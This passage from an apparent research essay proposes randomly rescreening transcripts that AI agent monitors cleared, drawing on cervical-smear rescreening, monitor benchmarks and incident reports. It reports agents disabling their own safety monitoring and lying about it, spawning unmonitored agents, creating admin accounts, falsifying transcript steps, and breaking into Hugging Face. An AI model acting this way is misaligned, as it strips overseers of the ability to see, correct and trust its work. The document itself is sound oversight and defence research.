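It also asks companies to make synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little. These figures would let outsiders do the multiplication above with actual numbers. But none of the recommendations asks for a random sample of cleared transcripts, so a company could follow them all and still not know what its monitor misses in real traffic. Nobody can be sure that synthetic attacks resemble real ones without knowing which real attacks the monitor misses.

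### What Anthropic has reread

The closest thing to random rescreening in Anthropic's April update is a manual check of the AI models that score other models during training and evaluation. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a "substantial minority" of which they chose by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on the scoring model's verdict. They did not see many important false negatives.

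This is the right kind of check, but Anthropic gives neither the number of transcripts nor the number of misses. At ten minutes per transcript, thirty hours would cover 180 transcripts. If a third of those (60) were random and none was a miss, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1 miss in 20 cleared transcripts. With ninety hours, the limit would be 1 in 60. "Not many" suggests that researchers found some misses, but nobody can calculate a rate without a count. For the monitors of internal agents, the update describes tests with planted attacks and attempts to defeat the monitor, but gives no miss rate from a random sample of cleared transcripts.

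Anthropic already has the basis for a second reading by machine. The monitor that reads prompts takes its 25 percent sample whether or not the other monitor flagged the exchange, so it reads some exchanges that the other monitor cleared. If people checked the cleared exchanges that the prompt monitor flagged, Anthropic could estimate how much the other monitor misses. The estimate would probably be too low, because both monitors are Claude models and may overlook the same things.

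### Counting the misses of a judge in use

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) is a rare comparison of a working AI judge with thorough human reading. It studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The conversations were simulated, in English and Mandarin, and most had five to nine customer messages. The AI judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed.

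To provide a reference for comparison, an analyst read the full conversations and the agent's actions in the ordering system, and recorded a fault as a pattern only if it recurred. In one batch, the analyst found nine patterns, and the automated system had caught two of them (22 percent, with a plausible range of 6 to 55 percent). In a batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 separate defects, none of which the gate had flagged.

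The system was better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It mostly missed faults that a reader can see only by comparing several steps, which are more serious for an agent that handles money. For instance, the agent might add something to the basket that the customer never ordered, or fail to place an order after the customer had confirmed it.

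But the judge had often recorded these faults. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected faults, 114 of them about the basket or the confirmation of an order. Since its scoring form had no category for such faults, it marked 113 of the 114 as problems of brand tone. The gate did not use the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. As with Anthropic's deleted jobs, the information was in the system, but the later stages lost it. It would have taken much less work to find these faults by reading the judge's notes on cleared cases than by rereading the conversations.

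Zhang and colleagues also point out that no statistical correction can make up for a gate that flags nothing, because the usual correction for a reader's errors then gives an estimate of zero or less, however many defects there are.

The human readers missed some defects too. Two annotators read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts and found defects in 15 and 9 of them, with 8 in common. If all their findings were genuine, the second annotator missed 7 of the 15 defective conversations that the first one found, so the judge's real miss rate may be even higher than the comparison suggests. But the simulated conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, so the system would probably catch a larger share of defects in ordinary orders. The exact figures don't carry over to monitors that look for sabotage, which use different instructions and often much stronger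 models.

### Miss rates and false alarms by model

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair has one response with misbehaviour and one harmless response to the same kind of request. The misbehaviour falls into three groups: breaches of safety rules or permissions, sycophancy and bias (such as adopting a wrong answer because the user suggested it), and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored instead of doing the task). Miss rates ranged from below 10 percent to about 70 percent.

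The benchmark gives detailed results for four of the models under two kinds of instruction. Under one, the monitor had to give only a verdict, and under the other, it also had to quote evidence.

| Model | Misses, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
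| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Asking for evidence reduced misses in all four models, but it also raised false alarms considerably in three of them. Miss rates also varied widely by kind of misbehaviour. With verdict-only instructions, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1 percent of the safety and permission breaches but 33 percent of the sycophancy and bias cases. GPT-4o-mini missed 49 and 29 percent respectively, so which kind is harder to detect depends on the model.

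These models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their error rates are out of date. The trade-off between misses and false alarms still matters because a company can't use a monitor with so many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, Gemini-2.5-Flash would flag 85 of them along with about 36,000 harmless ones. To cut the flags to the 50 or so runs a week that Anthropic's researchers read, a company has to raise the threshold or discard most flags, and either step will usually increase misses. A benchmark's miss rate is therefore relevant only if the company runs the monitor at a similar false-alarm rate.

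Training a monitor on known misbehaviour can make it worse at spotting other kinds. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59 percent to zero, but its miss rate for specification gaming in coding tasks rose to 86 percent. This is another reason to judge a retrained monitor on fresh random cases.

### Misbehaviour in ordinary coding sessions

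The number of misses in a sample of cleared transcripts depends on how common misbehaviour is. In August 2026, researchers published measurements from 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from their own work. They counted monitor evasion, where the agent weakened or skipped a check on its work without the user's permission, and overselling, where it made its work sound more complete or better tested than it was. In SWE-chat, 1.9 percent of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8 percent severe overselling.

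An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, made these classifications from detailed written criteria. The researchers tried the criteria on 100 randomly chosen sessions, spot-checked the cases the judge rated severe, and compared its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. They then had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe finding, and personally reviewed the disagreements.

Most of this effort went into removing false alarms. The second model reviewed only sessions that the first had flagged as severe, so it could lower the count but not raise it. The judge also had instructions to treat unclear cases as not severe, and the researchers found misleading omissions hard to detect because this required checking the whole transcript. The true rates in these sessions could well be higher. They may also not be typical of coding work in general, since one user accounted for almost half of the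 severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's instructions contained more review rules for the agent to break.

If 1.9 percent is roughly right for a company's own traffic, a monitor that misses 30 percent of such cases would leave about 6 misses in every 1,000 cleared transcripts. A modest random sample would find some of them. Deliberate sabotage is presumably much rarer. When OpenAI described its monitoring, it said it had not detected any.

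### Transcripts the monitor never received

A monitor can neither clear nor flag a transcript it never received, so a random sample of cleared transcripts will contain none of these. The same is true of slides that a scanner fails to image. If coverage gaps were unrelated to misbehaviour, they would lower the detection rate in proportion to the share of transcripts missed. Anthropic argued in April that its gaps were more like this than like a weakness its models would exploit. Later incidents show that gaps can coincide with weaker safeguards even if no model plans it.

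In one case that rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks. Staff learned of these agents only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, though its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

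The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in a different system, which screens conversations for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting that switched off blocking for outside contractors also switched off the logging of flags, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. Anthropic could run Claude Sonnet 5 over the conversations later only because it had kept the raw transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 came from deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse among those 62. This is reassuring to the extent that Sonnet 5 can be trusted to recognise misuse.

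Anthropic's monitoring of evaluations also had gaps. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but mostly it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company did not notice its models' unintended internet access, or three incidents in which they hacked real websites, until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. That first search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

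Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The other 472 million, about 98 percent, received only the first scan. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar severity. Coverage was much better than before, but finding four known cases is a weak test of a search. Even a method that detects only half of such incidents would find all four about 6 percent of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it ran the search. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

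Agents may also create gaps themselves. OpenAI's description of its monitoring includes examples of agents that tried to circumvent monitors and agents that called other versions of themselves to bypass restrictions. The company had seen no evidence of motives beyond the original task, such as self-preservation or scheming. The monitor's output includes only the attempts it caught. To find runs that never reached the monitor, a company needs to compare the transcripts that arrived with a separate count of all runs, kept where the agents cannot change it.

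## Setting up rescreening for an AI agent monitor

No AI company appears to have published a complete rescreening programme for its agent monitors, so the procedure below is a proposal adapted from methods used in cytology, legal document review and content moderation. Published evidence supports several of the steps, but the programme as a whole is untested.

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a week. The monitor flags 1,000, and people read all of them. It clears the other 999,000, and the company has enough staff to read 1,000 of those. They read 500 chosen uniformly at random, 300 that scored just below the flagging threshold and 200 in which the agent had powerful permissions, such as the ability to delete data or change access rules. At ten minutes each, those 1,000 readings take about 167 hours, or full-time work for four or five people. If a later filter discards some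 flags before a person sees them, the company should treat those runs as cleared.

### Listing every run

The list of runs should come from system logs, such as records of when each agent started and how much computing time it used, not from the monitor's output.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases of agents weakening their own monitoring. In one, an agent working on a repair disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team because it treated them as covered by an earlier instruction not to send chat messages. In the other, an agent removed a program's monitor while moving the program, then told the user it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. A list of cases for rescreening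 based on the monitor's verdicts would omit whatever that software did.

Pinterest's system for measuring harmful content avoids this problem. Dobi and colleagues draw their sample from logs of what users viewed, and they give items with no risk score a typical one so that new content can still be selected. A run with no monitor score should likewise stay on the list. Companies that buy access to agents need their own logs too. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, says that the monitoring system does not cover requests made through one of OpenAI's interfaces and that its alerts are not a complete audit history.

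A company could test whether the list is complete by tracing a random sample of activity back to the runs that caused it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a similar check. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board. The investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the activity, though small parts of most transcripts were missing. The company could run its check every week on 100 random file changes or network requests from its server logs. If all 100 trace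 back to listed runs, the rule of three implies that unlisted runs cause at most about 3 percent of such activity.

Agents must not be able to change the list or the transcripts. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says agents gained administrator access to the service that supplied their software packages, and responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified steps, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Those it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The company should keep a separate record of the commands its machines execute and compare it with each sampled run's transcript.

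Privacy rules may prevent a company from keeping transcripts. OpenAI offers customers Zero Data Retention, and its guide warns that alerts about those customers' requests may not include a reason. A business with good reasons not to let its AI supplier keep any data could store transcripts on its own systems and have its own staff read the sample, but the supplier would then learn only what the business chose to share. Internal transcripts can also contain employees' private messages, so the company should limit who reads them. It should count runs it cannot read as unread, not as clean. There is little published evidence on how much such limits weaken monitoring.

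### Choosing the unit of review

Reviewers could read single actions, whole runs or groups of linked runs. Single actions are quick to read, but many faults show up only when reviewers compare several steps, as Zhang and colleagues found with their ordering agent. A whole run includes the instructions, so reviewers can judge whether the agent was allowed to do what it did.

Some misbehaviour spans many runs. The agents in the Hugging Face incident divided up the work, and a single transcript might show only one agent testing a tool for another. The company should sample runs but let reviewers open any linked run, such as one the agent started or one that used the same files. If 1,200 linked runs took place in one week of the example, the 500 uniform readings would have about a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them. For a group of ten runs, the chance would be only 0.5 percent.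 If a reviewer follows the links from one sampled run and finds 1,199 more, the uniform sample still contains only one miss, and counting all 1,200 would greatly inflate the estimate.

A reviewer cannot read a long run in ten minutes. METR's transcripts often contained many millions of tokens, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of such a run has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a harmful action that appears in one place. It would be better to have software list every action that deletes data, uses credentials, changes permissions or contacts another system, and have the reviewer read all of those, plus some random stretches to check the software's list. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a joint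 paper with the UK AI Security Institute on how to build and validate tools for reading transcripts.

### Defining a miss

The company needs a written definition before anyone starts reading, because the choice of threshold can change the count severalfold, as it does with smears. A workable definition of a miss is a cleared run in which the agent did, attempted or concealed something that its instructions did not allow and that the company would have wanted a person to see. Three levels of severity are probably enough:

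| Level | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Broke an instruction, with effects that are easy to reverse | Skipped a test and described the work as fully tested |
| Serious | Exceeded its permissions or weakened a check on its work | Disabled alerts to the security team |
| Critical | Caused or prepared severe harm, or falsified records that reviewers rely on | Broke into another company's systems |

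The definition depends on what the agent did and leaves out its motives, which reviewers often can't establish. OpenAI said its October cases might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the company did not rate them among its most severe incidents. The scale above would put them in the middle because, although they may have caused little harm themselves, switching off an alert can hide something worse later.

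### Drawing the sample

The company should draw the sample after the runs have ended and the monitor has recorded its verdicts. It should first freeze the week's list of runs, then select from it using fresh random numbers on a machine that neither the agents nor the monitor can access. It should also store each run's chance of selection, which it will need to weight the findings.

The Hugging Face incident shows why secrecy matters. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer codes for their test. They did not simply submit them because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained the wrong way, though OpenAI was not running any such check. At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in the cases METR saw, the stated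 aim was always to fool the scorer, not a human. This is only indirect evidence about human review, but agents interested in tampering with transcripts to fool a nonexistent scorer might well exploit a predictable pattern in how a human reviewer chooses cases.

The company should also choose runs at random within the two targeted groups, so that it can use the results to estimate how many runs the monitor wrongly cleared in each group. In the example, 10,000 cleared runs a week score just below the threshold and 20,000 have powerful permissions.

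### Reading without the monitor's verdict

Reviewers should not know whether the monitor flagged or cleared a run. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a review in which the automatic labels were visible. One of its authors checked 90 records of agent runs, and for 67 of them confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately. The reviewer agreed with the automatic label on whether the agent's final answer was correct in all 67 comparable cases, all of which came from these quick confirmations. The paper says that this procedure favours agreement, so the review is weak evidence that the labels were right, though they may well have been.

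In the example, the company can put the 1,000 flagged runs and the 1,000 sampled cleared runs in one queue with the verdicts removed. A reviewer would then know only that the monitor had flagged about half of the runs, whereas a second reader of negative smears knows that all of them were cleared. Mixing the runs should also help keep reviewers alert. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. Urgent flags still have to go straight to a person, but the company can add copies to the queue later for other reviewers.

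The company should also plant about 20 known positives a week, on top of the 1,000 readings. The best cases to plant are earlier misses with the names and dates changed. If reviewers recognise 168 of the 240 planted over 12 weeks, their estimated sensitivity is 70 percent, with a plausible range of about 64 to 76 percent. As with planted slides, this may be an overestimate.

A second person should adjudicate every suspected miss. In one batch that Zhang and colleagues studied, a verifier was told to try to refute each finding. Of 147 suspected problems, the process confirmed 85 and explicitly refuted 22, which left 40 in neither group. The company should report such unresolved cases separately, because dropping them would make the monitor look better than it is.

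### What 12 clean weeks would show

Suppose reviewers find no misses for 12 weeks. They have read 6,000 uniformly chosen runs, so by the rule of three, up to 1 in 2,000 cleared runs could still be a miss. With 999,000 cleared runs a week, that is about 500 misses every week, or 6,000 over the whole period. The targeted groups have much tighter limits:

| Cleared runs | Runs per week | Human readings per week | Misses per week still possible after 12 clean weeks |
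|---|---|---|---|
| All, by uniform sample | 999,000 | 500 | 500 |
| With powerful permissions | 20,000 | 200 | 25 |
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 300 | 8 |

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every miss. If they recognise 70 percent, the first limit rises from 500 to about 710.

A clean record of this kind is weak evidence of the monitor's miss rate. If people confirm 100 of the 1,000 flagged runs each week as misbehaviour, the monitor could be missing 500 of 600 harmful runs, or 83 percent, without any miss appearing in the sample. The record does rule out common failures. If 6 in every 1,000 cleared runs were misses, as in the earlier example based on ordinary coding sessions, the first 500 readings would contain about three misses.

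Lowering the limit from 500 misses a week to 50 takes 60,000 clean readings. At 500 readings a week, that would take more than two years, and the company would certainly change its agents and its monitor in that time. If one of the 6,000 runs turns out to be a miss, the best estimate is about 170 misses a week, but the true number could plausibly be from 4 to 930.

### Holding back dangerous actions

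Some actions are too dangerous to review only afterwards. A limit of 25 misses a week among runs with powerful permissions is not enough protection if one of those misses could wipe out a company's main database. OpenAI's guide warns that its monitoring runs separately from the agent's work, so an action may already be complete when the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent does not undo it. The guide recommends human approval for consequential actions.

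A reasonable list of actions that should wait for a person is:

- deleting or overwriting data that has no backup;
- creating accounts or granting permissions;
- changing monitors, logs or alerts;
- sending credentials or sensitive data outside the company;
- starting other agents that the monitor does not cover.

A rule like this would have covered both October cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. But the system itself has to block the action until someone approves it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited unknown software flaws to reach the internet, and such agents won't ask for permission.

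The list also has to be short. Passi and Singh point out that agents lose much of their value if people must review every action, and that an approval prompt only looks like supervision if the person lacks the information to judge the action. If agents request a listed action in one run in 5,000, people have 200 decisions to make a week and can look at each properly. At one run in 50, they have 20,000 and will soon approve them without reading. The person who approves an action is another first reader and can miss things, so the company should have someone else reread a random sample of the approvals.

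### A second model that rereads everything

People can read only about one in 1,000 of the cleared runs, but a second AI model could read them all. Pinterest already uses an AI model to label over a million items a day, at about 5 percent of the cost of human labels. Those items are mostly images with short texts, and agent transcripts take far more work to label. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to study roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that rate, reading a week's million runs would cost $300 million. METR's transcripts were unusually long, and it analysed them repeatedly, so one quick reading of an ordinary run would cost far less.

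Suppose 400 cleared runs a week are misses, and the second model recognises 240 of them but not the other 160. It flags 3,000 cleared runs, including the 240. If people read a random 300 of the 3,000, they will find about 24 misses and can estimate that the 3,000 contain about 240. The company could take these 300 readings from those it had reserved for runs just below the threshold, because the second model can also flag runs the monitor scored very low. To catch all 240 misses, people would have to read all 3,000 runs, which is three times the reading budget for cleared runs.

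Reading the second model's flags will never reveal the other 160 misses. Only the uniform sample can reveal them, and it would do so slowly, since 12 weeks of readings would contain about one. The second model can reduce the number of misses, but however good it is, the company still needs the 6,000 human readings from the random sample to learn about the rest. Pinterest likewise sends a random part of its sampled items to people to check the AI's labels.

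Two models with similar instructions are likely to share blind spots. *Hodoscope* (2026), a paper on finding new kinds of misbehaviour, argues that nobody can assume AI judges will catch a category they haven't been primed to recognise. If each model misses 20 percent of harmful runs and their errors are independent, only 4 percent of harmful runs get past both. If half of the first model's misses are of a kind that neither model recognises, at least 10 percent do.

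METR had similar trouble with its AI assistants. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the assistant's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second assistant, asked to check the account, suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents had approved it. METR also could not rule out that the assistants were lying.

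Using a model from another developer, with different instructions, should help but probably won't remove the problem, because developers train their models on much of the same text. *Hodoscope* describes a method that summarises agents' actions, groups similar ones and shows people the behaviour that is unusually common in one set of runs compared with another. It doesn't need a list of known faults to start from. This could work well when a new model version does something the old one did not, but behaviour equally common in both would not stand out.

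### What a confirmed miss should trigger

After a confirmed miss, the company should search its stored transcripts for the same pattern, just as a laboratory rereads a woman's earlier smears after finding a serious lesion. In the example, the company stores 12 weeks of transcripts, covering 12 million runs. The search should start from a simple trace that every related run would leave, because a search for the harm alone can miss many of the runs that made it possible. METR's first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the steps in the intrusion. A later search for any use of the agents' message board found 1,196.

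The company then repairs the monitor. It should check that the new version flags the known misses, and test it on a fresh random sample of runs to find out what else the change affected. If the monitor flagged the problem but a later filter discarded the flag, the company should repair the filter instead.

The company should also reread more runs until it has a new record for the repaired monitor. Doubling the uniform sample to 1,000 runs a week would be a sensible start, along with extra runs from the kind of task where the miss occurred. Runs from the pattern search do not count towards the miss rate.

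Minor misses can go into an internal log, but serious and critical ones should go to senior management and to anyone whose systems or data the agent affected. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Such an investigation would look for the motives behind the misbehaviour and their origin in the model's training, which repairing the monitor does not change.

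A critical miss should also stop all runs that use the same model with similar permissions. OpenAI's timeline shows how hard that decision is without a rule. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents that were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, closed the gaps they knew of and let the tests resume on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to exchange messages, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main one.

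OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders responsible did not understand how important the message board was at the time. A written rule would have made a halt the default in June. The July restart suggests that a halt should last until the company understands why its agents misbehaved, since closing one gap left them just as likely to look for another. Such a rule will sometimes stop harmless work, but that is a minor drawback if the rule applies only to critical misses.

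### Where the comparison with Pap smears fails

Unlike slides, agents may behave differently when they expect someone to check. Drawing the sample in secret after the run ends prevents an agent from being careful only in the runs that people will read. If the agent behaves well in every run because any of them might be read, the check has helped. Concealment is harder to deal with. Separate machine records can expose a falsified transcript, but an agent that also controlled those records could leave reviewers nothing to find. The company also has to be careful about penalising the agent in training for every miss that reviewers catch. The agent may learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of avoiding it, and later samples would then look cleaner than they should.

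Cervical disease usually develops slowly enough for a later smear to catch what an earlier one missed, but an agent can do severe damage within hours. In the Hugging Face attack, agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A weekly sample is too slow to stop this, so the company has to rely on holding back dangerous actions and on technical barriers. Rescreening may still catch earlier signs, which are the nearest equivalent to precancerous changes. OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for one another on an internal service by mid-May, and they took administrator control of it two weeks before the attack. A model that waits for one good opportunity to cause harm might give no such warning, though.

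A biopsy provides evidence about a woman's disease that does not depend on how anyone read the slide. Some kinds of agent misbehaviour also leave evidence outside the transcript. A deleted file is missing regardless of what is in the transcript, and an ordering agent's mistakes appear in the order it placed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI made the connection four days later, partly because both companies had found the same stolen credentials. But if an agent subtly distorts a piece of safety research, the result may look like an ordinary finding. The company could have other people repeat a random sample of the agents' experiments. This is the closest equivalent to a biopsy, but it costs much more than reading a transcript.

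People also find long transcripts difficult to judge, and there is little evidence on how well they do it. The clearest figures come from the two annotators who read Zhang and colleagues' short ordering conversations. One missed about half of the defective conversations that the other found. They agreed on 90 percent of the conversations, but because defects were rare, they would have agreed on 74 percent by chance. Readers probably miss more when transcripts are thousands of times as long and full of code and the agents' own jargon. METR believed that a person with enough time would have avoided most of its AI assistants' errors, but it had far too little time to read everything.

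Planted cases give the company a rough measure of this weakness. If reviewers recognise only 30 percent of them, the limit after 12 clean weeks rises from 500 misses a week to nearly 1,700. The company would then do better to have its reviewers read fewer runs more thoroughly. Halving the number of runs they read would lower the limit if the extra time let them recognise more than 60 percent of planted cases.
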